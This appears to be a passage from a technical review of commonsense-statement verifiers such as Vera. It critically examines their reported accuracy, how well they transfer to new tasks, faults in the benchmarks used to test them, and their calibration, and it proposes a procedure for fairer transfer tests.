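Starting from Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned version of T5, gave slightly worse results than starting from the plain model. Within the T5 family, accuracy rose steadily with encoder size and showed no sign of levelling off at 5 billion parameters, so a larger T5-style encoder would probably make a better verifier. The LLaMA result is a reason not to assume the same of every model with more parameters.

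### A reported improvement on Vera

The contrastive loss relies on whatever similar statements are already in the data. In *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation*, a separate team, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), create similar statements deliberately. Their method, CCSG, replaces critical words in the training statements and uses the altered versions in contrastive training. It has no multi-class loss. They report an average accuracy of 87.49% across nine datasets, compared with 84.42% for Vera.

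The two averages in this comparison appear to measure different things, so it does not establish that CCSG is better. Liu, Feng and colleagues give a formula for per-statement accuracy, but their figures for Vera are identical to those in Vera's own tables, which use multiple-choice accuracy for every dataset with choices.

Ranking accuracy and per-statement accuracy can differ greatly when a question has many choices. QASC has eight choices per question, so a model that always answered "false" would have a per-statement accuracy of 87.5%. Vera's 73.3% on QASC is not comparable with that figure, because it is the share of questions on which Vera ranked the one correct statement above the seven others. If Vera accepted only its top-ranked statement for each question, every question it got wrong would produce two errors among eight statements, one false statement accepted and one true statement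 rejected, and its per-statement accuracy would be 93.3%. On a two-choice dataset, the two accuracies would be equal.

The training data also differ. CCSG was trained on COPA and CODAH before being tested on them, whereas Vera was trained on neither.

The reported averages also contain errors. The CCSG row in the main comparison averages 88.09%, not the printed 87.49%. A second table gives different CCSG results for ComVE and Com2Sense, and with those results the row does average 87.49%.

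Their ablation is better evidence for the method because it compares two versions of their own model. Without the counterfactual samples, the reported average drops to 81.11%, although the individual results in that row average 79.14%. The samples seem to add between six and eight points. Some of this gain could come from scores that are better centred on the threshold rather than from better ranking. Running Vera's public weights on the same statements and reporting both kinds of accuracy for both models would show which verifier is stronger.

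### Scoring heads and token probabilities

Vera computes its score with a layer on top of the hidden vector. A developer could instead train the probabilities that a language model already assigns to text. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares these two designs for reward models, which score how good a response y is for a prompt x.

An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden vector, r = u·h, as Vera does. An implicit reward model uses the probability π(y|x) that the language model gives to the response's own tokens, compared with the probability π_ref(y|x) before training:

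r = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Razin and colleagues trained both from the same language models and on the same pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Both used the loss −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ is the sigmoid. Vera's multi-class loss reduces to this formula for a group of two statements.

They then worked out how one training step on such a pair changes the reward of a new response, assuming that the hidden vectors stay fixed. For the explicit model, the change is

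Δr = η g × h_new·(h⁺ − h⁻)

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The reward rises if the new response's vector aligns better with the preferred response than with the rejected one. The wording matters only through the vector, and since pretrained models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, a paraphrase should benefit too.

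For the implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Token probabilities at each position sum to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, even though both express agreement. A training step can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same as the preferred one.

When every response is a single token, the difference between the two rewards in a training pair depends only on the output weights of those two tokens. Training therefore does not change the weights of tokens that never occur in the training data. Razin and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy at ranking such tokens stays at 50%, while the explicit model can rank them correctly if the hidden vectors separate good responses from bad ones.

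Razin and colleagues found the same weakness on longer responses in an experiment with four small language models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training data preferred responses that agreed over ones that disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. This was far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement whenever the wording was new.

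They also trained both designs on larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average ranking accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
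| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit design is clearly more robust than the implicit one to changes of wording, but not to changes of subject. It still lost almost nine points on paraphrases and translations. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

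Razin and colleagues found that an implicit model could learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. Some researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse than explicit ones because they must learn to do both. The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it never produced a valid route.

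Asking the model whether the answer is correct and using the probability of the token "Yes" as the score avoids the implicit model's weakness, even though this score is also based on token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that it behaves much like a scoring head, because the model has to summarize the whole input before it produces that token. Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 show a similar difference without extra training. On the 16 seen multiple-choice benchmarks, asking for a yes or no gave an accuracy of 76.3%, while ranking statements by the probability of their text gave 66.0%.

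### Training without labels

All the methods described so far need labels. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced labels with rules of logical consistency in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*. Their verifier, LOVER, judges worked solutions to questions. Like a truth probe, it leaves the language model unchanged.

The language model first writes several solutions to a question. LOVER makes two versions of each, one ending with "This is a true answer." and one with "This is a false answer." It takes the model's activations at the last token, from a middle layer, and passes them through a small neural network that gives each version a probability of being valid. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. Training then minimizes the sum of three losses:

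- Negation consistency: (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The two probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0.
- Consistency within a group: the squared differences between the probabilities of solutions that reach the same final answer.
- Consistency between groups: (Σp⁺ − 1)², with one solution taken from each group of identical answers, plus the entropy of these probabilities. Exactly one answer should be true, and the entropy term stops the network from spreading the probability evenly.

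The last rule serves the same purpose as Vera's multi-class loss, but it does not need labels showing which answer is correct. It also helps with an ambiguity in the negation rule, which a network could satisfy equally well by calling every true solution false and every false one true. That reversal would break the last rule if a question has three or more different answers, because at least two would be called true, but not if it has only two answers.

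Even so, the three rules reward consistency rather than truth. A network could satisfy them by always favouring one answer for some irrelevant reason. The method works only if truth is among the easiest consistent patterns to find in the activations, and experiments have to test whether it is.

To choose an answer, LOVER averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ for each solution, then scores each group of identical answers by its highest value ("max") or by the sum of its values ("sum"). Summing also favors answers that more solutions reach. The table below shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is for the same network trained with correct labels.

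| Language model | Majority vote | LOVER (max) | LOVER (sum) | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.8% | 50.4% | 53.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 8B | 76.0% | 70.6% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 89.5% | 83.5% | 91.4% | 92.1% |

Across three language models and four datasets, the "sum" version beat majority voting by an average of 3.3 points and came within 2.0 points of the network trained with labels. Wang and colleagues say it was the most accurate in every setting, but with Qwen on HotpotQA, majority voting scored higher, 83.4% to 82.8%. The "max" version ignores the votes, so it is a better test of the verifier's own judgement. With Llama and Qwen, it did worse than majority voting on GSM8K. LOVER is therefore better evidence for weighting votes by a learned score than for judging a solution in isolation.

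Removing the rules one at a time supports this reading. With Mistral on GSM8K, dropping the rule between groups reduced the "sum" version from 53.1% to 50.0%, but the "max" version from 50.4% to 38.1%. Without that rule, the network tends to give every "true answer" version a probability of 1 and every "false answer" version a probability of 0, so it no longer distinguishes good solutions from bad ones and only the votes can decide the answer.

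The rule between groups also assumes that one of the sampled solutions is correct. In support, Wang and colleagues report that ten samples from Qwen2.5 included a correct answer on 91.43% of GSM8K questions. That figure is hard to reconcile with the labelled version's 92.1% accuracy, because selection cannot succeed when every sample is wrong. The two figures may come from models of different sizes or from different numbers of samples.

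This approach could train a verifier like Vera on unlabelled groups of statements in which exactly one is true. For a single statement, it could use only the negation rule.

### Rewarding correct judgements

In mathematics, a simple program can supply the labels by comparing a final answer with a reference. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such labels for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earned a reward.

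Chen and colleagues' model first writes eight solutions to each problem, and the program marks them right or wrong. They discard malformed or overlong solutions and any problem on which every attempt failed. They then choose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from a wide range of problems, so that the model cannot earn rewards by always giving the same verdict. Vera's separate averages for true and false statements serve a similar purpose.

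The model then receives a problem with one of its solutions, reasons in writing and gives a verdict. It does this eight times, and the reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. To weight each attempt, the training algorithm subtracts the average of the eight rewards from that attempt's reward and divides the difference by their standard deviation. If a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and six of the eight are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight verdicts are correct, or all are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that example.

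Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 in this way for 1,000 steps. For comparison, they trained the same models to solve the problems, rewarding correct answers. They then asked each model to judge solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the share of verdicts that were correct.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
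|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems did little to improve their verification or even harmed it, while training them directly on verification helped considerably. For the largest model, direct training beat learning to solve problems by only 0.7 points, so these experiments leave it unclear whether larger models need separate training as verifiers. The absolute scores are also hard to judge without knowing what share of the solutions were correct. If 70% were, always answering "correct" would score higher than every model in the table.

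The model can work through a calculation before deciding, which makes the method more flexible than Vera's but also slower, since Vera needs only one pass through its encoder and generates no text. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics. No program can work out the label for a commonsense statement, so the rewards would have to come from existing labelled data such as Vera's statement groups.

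Learning to verify also made the models better at solving problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to verify solved 38.4% of problems, almost as many as the model trained to solve them (38.9%), and its solutions were about a quarter as long. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the share solved to 40.3%. The two smaller models did slightly better when trained only to verify than when trained only to solve (21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest, and 29.5% against 28.5% for the middle one).

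## Testing transfer to tasks the verifier was not trained on

A verifier can do well on new questions from a familiar dataset partly by learning how that dataset's authors write. To find out how much carries over to other tasks, Liu and colleagues tested Vera on 29 benchmarks. Vera had trained on questions from 17 of them, the "seen" benchmarks, and was tested on different questions from the same datasets. It had trained on no questions from the other 12, the "unseen" benchmarks. Liu and colleagues call five of these "type 1", because their tasks resemble ones in the training data, and seven "type 2", because their tasks differ more from the training tasks. In HellaSwag, a type 2 benchmark, the model has to pick the right ending for a description of an event.

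The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with every benchmark counting equally. The last row is calculated from the number of choices per question.

| Model | Seen (17) | Unseen, type 1 (5) | Unseen, type 2 (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera (T5) | 85.51 | 81.65 | 83.37 |
| Flan-T5 | 79.50 | 77.62 | 78.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.41 | 71.03 | 78.87 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 72.35 | 77.40 | 70.29 |
| Random guessing | 34.5 | 36.8 | 39.3 |

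The three columns contain different questions, of different difficulty and with different numbers of choices, so a drop in Vera's score from one column to the next may have nothing to do with training. Vera's row therefore doesn't show that distant tasks are easier for it than similar ones, or that it loses only two to four points on tasks it was not trained on.

Comparing models within a column is safer. Vera led GPT-3.5 by 10.1 points on the seen benchmarks, 10.6 on type 1 and 4.5 on type 2. This suggests that Vera's advantage carries over to similar tasks and shrinks on distant ones. The evidence is only rough, because GPT-3.5's training data may have included some of these benchmarks.

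### Results on each unseen set

| Benchmark | Type | Guessing | Vera | Flan-T5 | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 1 | 50 | 94.51 | 90.48 | 85 |
| COPA | 1 | 50 | 93.40 | 93.00 | 64 |
| NumerSense | 1 | 9 | 66.50 | 57.50 | 69 |
| PROST | 1 | 25 | 60.40 | 51.90 | 69 |
| Spatial Commonsense | 1 | 50 | 93.44 | 95.23 | 100 |
| SWAG | 2 | 25 | 76.30 | 69.20 | 57 |
| HellaSwag | 2 | 25 | 85.90 | 64.55 | 40 |
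| CODAH | 2 | 25 | 88.60 | 89.60 | 66 |
| Story Cloze Test | 2 | 50 | 98.56 | 98.45 | 93 |
| αNLI | 2 | 50 | 83.94 | 80.81 | 75 |
| StrategyQA | 2 | 50 | 65.07 | 61.14 | 70 |
| CREAK | 2 | 50 | 85.19 | 88.48 | 91 |

Vera did very well on WSC, where the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. But Winogrande, the largest of Vera's training question sets, is a scaled-up version of the same challenge, so the WSC score is good evidence of transfer to a new dataset but weak evidence of transfer to a new task. COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and none of the training question sets resembles it as closely. Vera's score of 93.40% on COPA is therefore stronger evidence of transfer to a new task.

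The low scores also mean different things. NumerSense asks for a missing number, such as how many legs a bird has, and offers eleven choices, so 66.50% is far above guessing. PROST tests physical reasoning with four choices, and 60.40% leaves a lot of room for improvement. StrategyQA is the weakest result, because Vera scores only 12 points above the 53.3% that a verifier would get by rejecting everything (122 of the 229 statements are false). Its questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, require several facts that people rarely state together. With so few statements, Vera's score also has a margin of error of about six points either way.

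About two thirds of Vera's total lead over Flan-T5 on the seven type 2 benchmarks comes from HellaSwag, where Vera scored 21 points higher. Without HellaSwag, its average lead falls from 4.5 points to 1.7.

GPT-4 beat Vera on seven of the 29 benchmarks, including PROST, StrategyQA, CREAK and CommonsenseQA 2.0. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, which Vera was trained on, GPT-4 scored 81% and Vera 68.60%. The seven include all four yes/no benchmarks, probably because of how Liu and colleagues scored GPT-4.

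### Contamination, ties and small samples

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Flan-T5's training data included 11 of the 12 unseen sets, which makes Vera's lead in the last two columns of averages more impressive. However, Flan-T5 was slightly ahead on Spatial Commonsense, the only unseen set that was new to both models, and one benchmark is not enough to determine which model transfers better.

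Flan-T5 reached only 64.55% on HellaSwag, so training on that task seems to have helped it less than one might expect. It had probably learned to choose or write an ending, whereas the test required a yes or no answer about a whole passage. OpenAI has not published the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so outsiders cannot check whether it included the test tasks.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 had a different disadvantage, because their answers counted only as 1 or 0, with random noise to break ties. The table shows an invented two-choice question about why a street was wet. The probabilities in the third column are also invented, and represent what the model computes internally but does not output.

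| Statement | Label | Hidden probability of "yes" | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street was wet because it had rained all night. | correct | 0.99 | 1 |
| The street was wet because a neighbour had emptied a bucket. | incorrect | 0.70 | 1 |

Both statements are believable, so the model answers "yes" to both. The hidden probabilities would rank them correctly, but the recorded scores are equal, so the ranking depends on noise and is wrong half the time. Suppose the model separates the two statements correctly on 60 of 100 questions and says "yes" to both on the other 40. Its expected accuracy is 60 + 20 = 80%. If the hidden probabilities favoured the correct choice in 36 of the 40 ties, a test that used them would have given 60 + 36 = 96%.

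In general, let a be the share of correct statements that get a "yes" and b the share of incorrect ones that do. On two-choice questions, the expected accuracy is then

½ (1 + a − b)

When there are two choices and ties are broken at random, the expected accuracy of a model that answers only yes or no is the average of its accuracy on correct statements (a) and on incorrect ones (1 − b). Such a model therefore gains nothing from having two choices to compare, while Vera can still rank a statement it scores 0.9 above one it scores 0.8. More choices put the yes-or-no model at a greater disadvantage, because if it accepts the correct statement and two others, it has a one in three chance of being marked right.

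The results fit this explanation well. ChatGPT beat GPT-3.5 on all four yes/no benchmarks, where ties cannot occur, but trailed it by almost 15 points on the seen multiple-choice sets, where GPT-3.5's logits were available. GPT-4 averaged 85.5% on the yes/no benchmarks against Vera's 78.1%, but 70.7% on the 25 multiple-choice sets against Vera's 85.3%. On COPA, a benchmark built from pairs of plausible alternatives, GPT-4 scored 64%. A model that never preferred the wrong choice but tied on 72% of the questions would get the same score. Liu and colleagues' claim that Vera outperformed GPT-4 therefore holds for the test they ran, but it is weak evidence of which model knew more. Rounding Vera's scores to 0 or 1 before ranking would have made the comparison fair.

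Liu and colleagues do not state how many questions they gave GPT-4, but it was almost certainly about 100 per set. All 29 of its scores are whole percentages, which is automatic with 100 questions and would be extremely unlikely with, say, the 1,371 statements in CREAK. They also ran GPT-4 with five worked examples in the prompt, and those scores include 89.11% and 31.31%, which equal 90/101 and 31/99.

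At that size, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. GPT-4's 12-point lead on CommonsenseQA 2.0 is too large to be luck. Its leads on PROST (8.6 points) and CREAK (5.8) are borderline, and its lead on StrategyQA (4.9) could easily be chance. Vera and the other open models probably answered at most 2,000 questions per set, since their scores on the largest benchmarks are all multiples of 0.05.

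Later work has used these figures as a baseline for other verifiers. Liu, Feng and colleagues report that CCSG beats GPT-4 by 11.69 points, using the GPT-4 scores from Vera's tests. Those scores rely on the same tie-breaking and small samples, and the comparison is between GPT-4's average over six datasets and CCSG's average over nine.

### The cost of judging one statement at a time

Vera has a handicap of its own, because it never sees the alternatives, and its question-answering counterpart led it by 1.5 points.

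Such a gap could arise because a verifier scores each choice in a separate run. Suppose the correct choice should get a logit 1 higher than its closest rival. If the verifier's estimate of each logit has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the verifier ranks the pair wrongly about 24% of the time. A model that processes both choices together can estimate the difference directly. It can also use what distinguishes them, for example that both are possible but only one answers the question.

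*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) describes errors of this kind in models that score options separately. In some cases, the model scored an option on its general plausibility and gave too little weight to conditions in the question. In others, the question had several sensible readings, so more than one option was defensible.

The small gap of 1.5 points is between two models trained on the same data, each in the format it was tested on. Models trained only to answer questions lost more when Liu and colleagues used them to verify statements. UnifiedQA-v2, for example, averaged just 56% on the seen sets as a verifier. Part of Vera's lead over such models therefore comes from practice with the format. The 1.5-point gap was also measured only on seen sets, so it could be larger or smaller on new tasks.

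### Faults in the benchmarks

HellaSwag supplies much of Vera's type 2 lead, so its quality matters. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, and compared a sample of the annotations with human ones. The correct endings come from video descriptions and from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The wrong endings come from the original GPT model of 2018. According to the annotations, 85.1% of questions have at least one thoroughly implausible wrong ending. One is a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Grammatical errors or typos appear in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings but only 24.1% of the correct endings.

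A model can exploit such differences without reading the description. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the description, 68% of predictions stayed the same on average, and all ten models they tested this way still answered 18% of the questions correctly. They ran the same check on other benchmarks with one model, Gemma 3 12B.

| Benchmark | Guessing | With the question text | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
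| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Global PIQA (English) | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |

Only Winogrande passes, with accuracy falling to chance. Its choices are single words, which give little away on their own.

This fault matters less for a verifier, because the sentence about vinyl seats is implausible and should get a low score. But HellaSwag doesn't show that Vera relates an ending to the events before it. Vera may also have had an advantage in spotting machine-written text, because its training data included many falsehoods written by language models. Scoring the endings alone with Vera would show how much of its 85.90% depends on the description.

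The benchmark does test transfer to longer statements. Its statements have a median length of 103 tokens, while the median in each of Vera's training sets is below 40. Vera's published code cuts inputs at 128 tokens, and more than a tenth of the benchmark's statements are longer than that. If the test used the same limit, Vera scored some statements with part of the ending missing.

HellaSwag also has questions that no verifier could reliably get right. According to the annotations, 8.0% have several correct endings and 1.1% have the wrong ending labelled best. A perfect verifier that chose at random between two correct endings would lose about five points in total from these two problems. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, credits Chizhov and colleagues with a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag. They warn that strict filtering would remove most of the questions based on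 video descriptions and leave mainly how-to instructions.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found similar problems elsewhere and identifies three recurring sources of wrong labels: rules that mark an answer correct because it fits the procedure used to construct the item, errors copied from earlier benchmarks, and items with no stable best answer. Items without a stable best answer may be acceptable in training, where noise averages out, but they make poor test questions. Vera's conversion to statements also assigns labels by a construction rule, marking every second-best choice "incorrect".

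Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers look for ways to narrow the search. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replace the wrong choices with unrelated city names, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still miss it, they treat the failure only as a reason for a person to review the question, because it may come from a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question, or the replacement itself.

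*Just Ask Jev* (2026) examines items where a trained detector of AI misbehaviour disagreed with a benchmark's labels. Reading these items revealed defects that changed the labels in eight of 24 benchmarks. But most disagreements were not clear mistakes in the data. Of the 169 items left after excluding two benchmarks that dominated the pool, 35% were the detector's own errors and 4% were definite defects in a labelling rule or definition. The method is also biased because it finds wrong labels that lower the detector's score but misses those that agree with the detector.

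An audit of test data is most useful when it reports how much the faults affect scores. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of decision models used inside AI agents, found 42 test records with conflicting labels and 56 whose inputs also appeared in the development data. Excluding all 98 changed no group score by more than 3.5 points for any of 18 systems. A shift of that size would matter little where models differ widely, but it would remove most of Vera's four-point lead over Flan-T5 on the type 1 sets.

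### Newer tests of transfer

*Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Vera on ranking statements by degree of plausibility, which its training labels do not cover. Given an object such as a penguin, a model has to order up to 18 possible colours, shapes or materials by how typical they are. In a smaller test, it has to rank answers to 55 open-ended questions by human preference.

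Cui and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table compares Vera with the best of several general language models, which either were asked directly to rank the options or ranked them by the probability of the text. The last column shows Cui and colleagues' own method, ComPaSS, with the best base model for each test.

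| Test | Vera | Best general language model | ComPaSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours (CoDa) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Colours (ViComTe) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Shapes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Materials | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Vera was slightly ahead of the general models on colours and behind them on the rest, so its large lead on multiple-choice questions did not carry over. This is probably because Vera learned to separate correct statements from incorrect ones, and its labels contain no information about whether black or white is the more typical colour for a penguin.

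ComPaSS uses no plausibility labels. It compares the vector for "There is a penguin" with the vector for the same sentence plus a colour, and treats a smaller change as more plausible. On colours and shapes, it did best with models trained on images as well as text, which suggests that part of what Vera lacks is visual knowledge that people seldom write down. However, ComPaSS can only compare options, because it has no threshold for deciding whether a single statement is correct.

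A second line of work trains predictors of whether a language model's answer is right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict this from eight language models' answers to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The predictor reads the question, the full response and the name of the model that wrote it, so it has more information than Vera. The team used the same test questions for every model, so no test question appeared in training with another model's answer.

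They then applied this general predictor to two language models they had not used in training it, and separately to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For comparison, they trained a specific predictor on each target.

| Target | Accuracy, general | Accuracy, specific | AUROC, general | AUROC, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini's answers to MMLU | 80.0% | 78.7% | 0.876 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-32B's answers to MMLU | 87.1% | 87.3% | 0.877 | 0.876 |
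| Answers to TriviaQA | 82.8% | 84.4% | 0.896 | 0.895 |

Performance barely dropped when predictors were applied to new language models. This fits another of the paper's findings, that models have little special insight into their own answers. Llama-3-70B was no better than Qwen2.5-72B at predicting, from the question alone, whether Llama-3-70B would answer correctly. A predictor seems to rely mainly on its own knowledge of the subject and on patterns that many models share.

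On TriviaQA, the general predictor ranked answers as well as the specific one but was less accurate at sorting them into right and wrong. Its scores no longer matched the true frequencies, and refitting them on 5% of the TriviaQA data raised its accuracy to 84.4%. Low accuracy on an unseen task can therefore come from a badly placed threshold even when the ranking is good. This could also be true of Vera's yes/no benchmarks, although Liu and colleagues found that 0.5 was generally close to the best threshold. TriviaQA and MMLU both test factual knowledge, so the ranking might also get worse on a task less similar to MMLU.

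### A procedure for a fair transfer test

These problems suggest a procedure for testing the next verifier:

1. Hold out whole families of tasks. WSC should not count as unseen if Winogrande is in the training data, and SWAG and HellaSwag belong on the same side of the split.
2. Search every model's training data for the test sets and for near-copies of individual questions, including the baselines' data. Where a developer keeps the data secret, use questions written after the model's training ended.
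3. Test the benchmark before the verifier. Remove the question text to see whether the choices give the answer away, and have people read a random sample of items, including ones the verifier got right. Report the scores with and without the faulty items.
4. Give every model the same questions and apply the same metric to the same kind of output. If one model can only answer yes or no, either ask it for a number from 0 to 100 or round the other models' scores as well.
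5. Train a reference verifier on the held-out task's own training questions, as Xiao and colleagues did for TriviaQA. The gap between it and the transferred verifier measures the cost of transfer, which Vera's seen and unseen averages cannot.
6. Report each set separately, with its guessing rate, number of questions and margin of error. For yes/no sets, give AUROC beside accuracy at the fixed threshold. At accuracies near 80%, detecting a four-point difference reliably takes roughly 1,500 questions per model, or fewer if the models answer the same questions and the analysis compares them one by one.

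## Turning scores into probabilities

A verifier can rank statements well on a new task and still give scores that don't match how often the statements are true, as Xiao and colleagues' predictor did on TriviaQA. This mismatch matters when someone reads a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the statement is correct, or sets a cutoff to keep errors below a fixed rate, but not when the task is to pick the best of four answers.

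### Calibration error

To check calibration, researchers sort statements into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its statements that are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |t_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of statements in bin b, N is the total number of statements, t_b is the share of the bin's statements that are true, and s_b is their average score. The table shows the calculation for an invented set of 100 statements.

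| Bin | Statements | Average score | Share true | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| High | 40 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.10. Most of it comes from overconfidence, since the scores in the outer bins are closer to 0 or 1 than the share of statements in those bins that are true. Liu and colleagues use the same formula with ten bins.

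A verifier can have a low ECE without being useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith et al., 2025) gives the example of a "climatological forecast", which assigns the same probability to every case. If half of all statements are true, a verifier that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the verifier's score and the label (1 or 0), penalizes this. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. A verifier that gives every true statement 0.8 and every false one 0.2 has a worse ECE (0.20) but a much better Brier score (0.04).

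*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) used the Brier score to test the confidence that 15 leading language models state in words. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. The baseline was 0.1875, the score for guessing among four choices and always stating 25% confidence. Several models scored worse than the baseline despite reasonable accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a developer who asks a general language model for a probability has to test its calibration separately.

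### Temperature scaling

To correct Vera's overconfidence, Liu and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the sigmoid:

s = σ(z / T)

As an illustration, with T = 2 (not Vera's own value), a logit of 3 becomes 1.5, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.82. A logit of −3 becomes −1.5, and the score rises from 0.05 to 0.18. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so rankings, multiple-choice accuracy and AUROC stay the same. It also keeps each logit's sign, so every statement's score stays on the same side of 0.5.

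Scaling does change which statements pass other cutoffs. With T = 2, a statement needs a raw logit of 4.4 to score 0.9, compared with 2.2 without scaling, so a filter that keeps statements scoring above 0.9 will keep fewer of them.

Liu and colleagues chose T by minimizing ECE on the combined development sets of the seen benchmarks. A weakness of this criterion is that a very large T pushes every score to 0.5, which gives a perfect ECE on a set where half the statements are true. This was probably not a problem here, because about 34% of the statements in these development sets are true, so scores of 0.5 would have given an ECE of 16%. Minimizing the Brier score would avoid this weakness.

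After scaling, Vera's ECE was at most 3% on the seen and unseen benchmarks. This is a good result, close to the smallest error the test could detect. The two yes/no sets among the type 2 benchmarks contain 1,600 statements in total. With that many statements, a perfectly calibrated verifier whose scores were spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 2.5% by chance alone.

However, Liu and colleagues computed ECE only on yes/no sets, which make up four of the 29 benchmarks. In all four, between 47% and 50% of statements are true, so the result provides little evidence about calibration on streams where true statements are much rarer or more common.

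On three sets of statements written by language models, Vera's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 8%. Vera had trained on other statements from two of these sets, so only the third, with 591 statements, tests its calibration on an unfamiliar generator. A score of 0.80 on text written by a language model may therefore be off by several percentage points, and possibly by more if the model is newer.

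Temperature scaling also needs scores that already rank verdicts sensibly. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) studied language models that judge other models' output. When the judges wrote their verdicts in a structured format, the probabilities of the answer tokens rose above 0.999, so reliable and doubtful verdicts looked almost the same. With three Qwen3.5 models, confidence tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49. No positive T can correct this, because temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores.

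Qi and colleagues instead estimated confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for instance from whether its individual checks agreed with its final verdict. This raised AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.70 on the Qwen models, which is better than chance but weak.

### Errors that cancel out

ECE compares the average score in each bin with the fraction of statements that are true, so opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.8 to 100 statements about physical objects and 100 about social situations. If 95 of the first group and 65 of the second are true, the bin is 80% true and looks perfectly calibrated. Temperature scaling cannot separate the groups, because it maps equal logits to equal probabilities.

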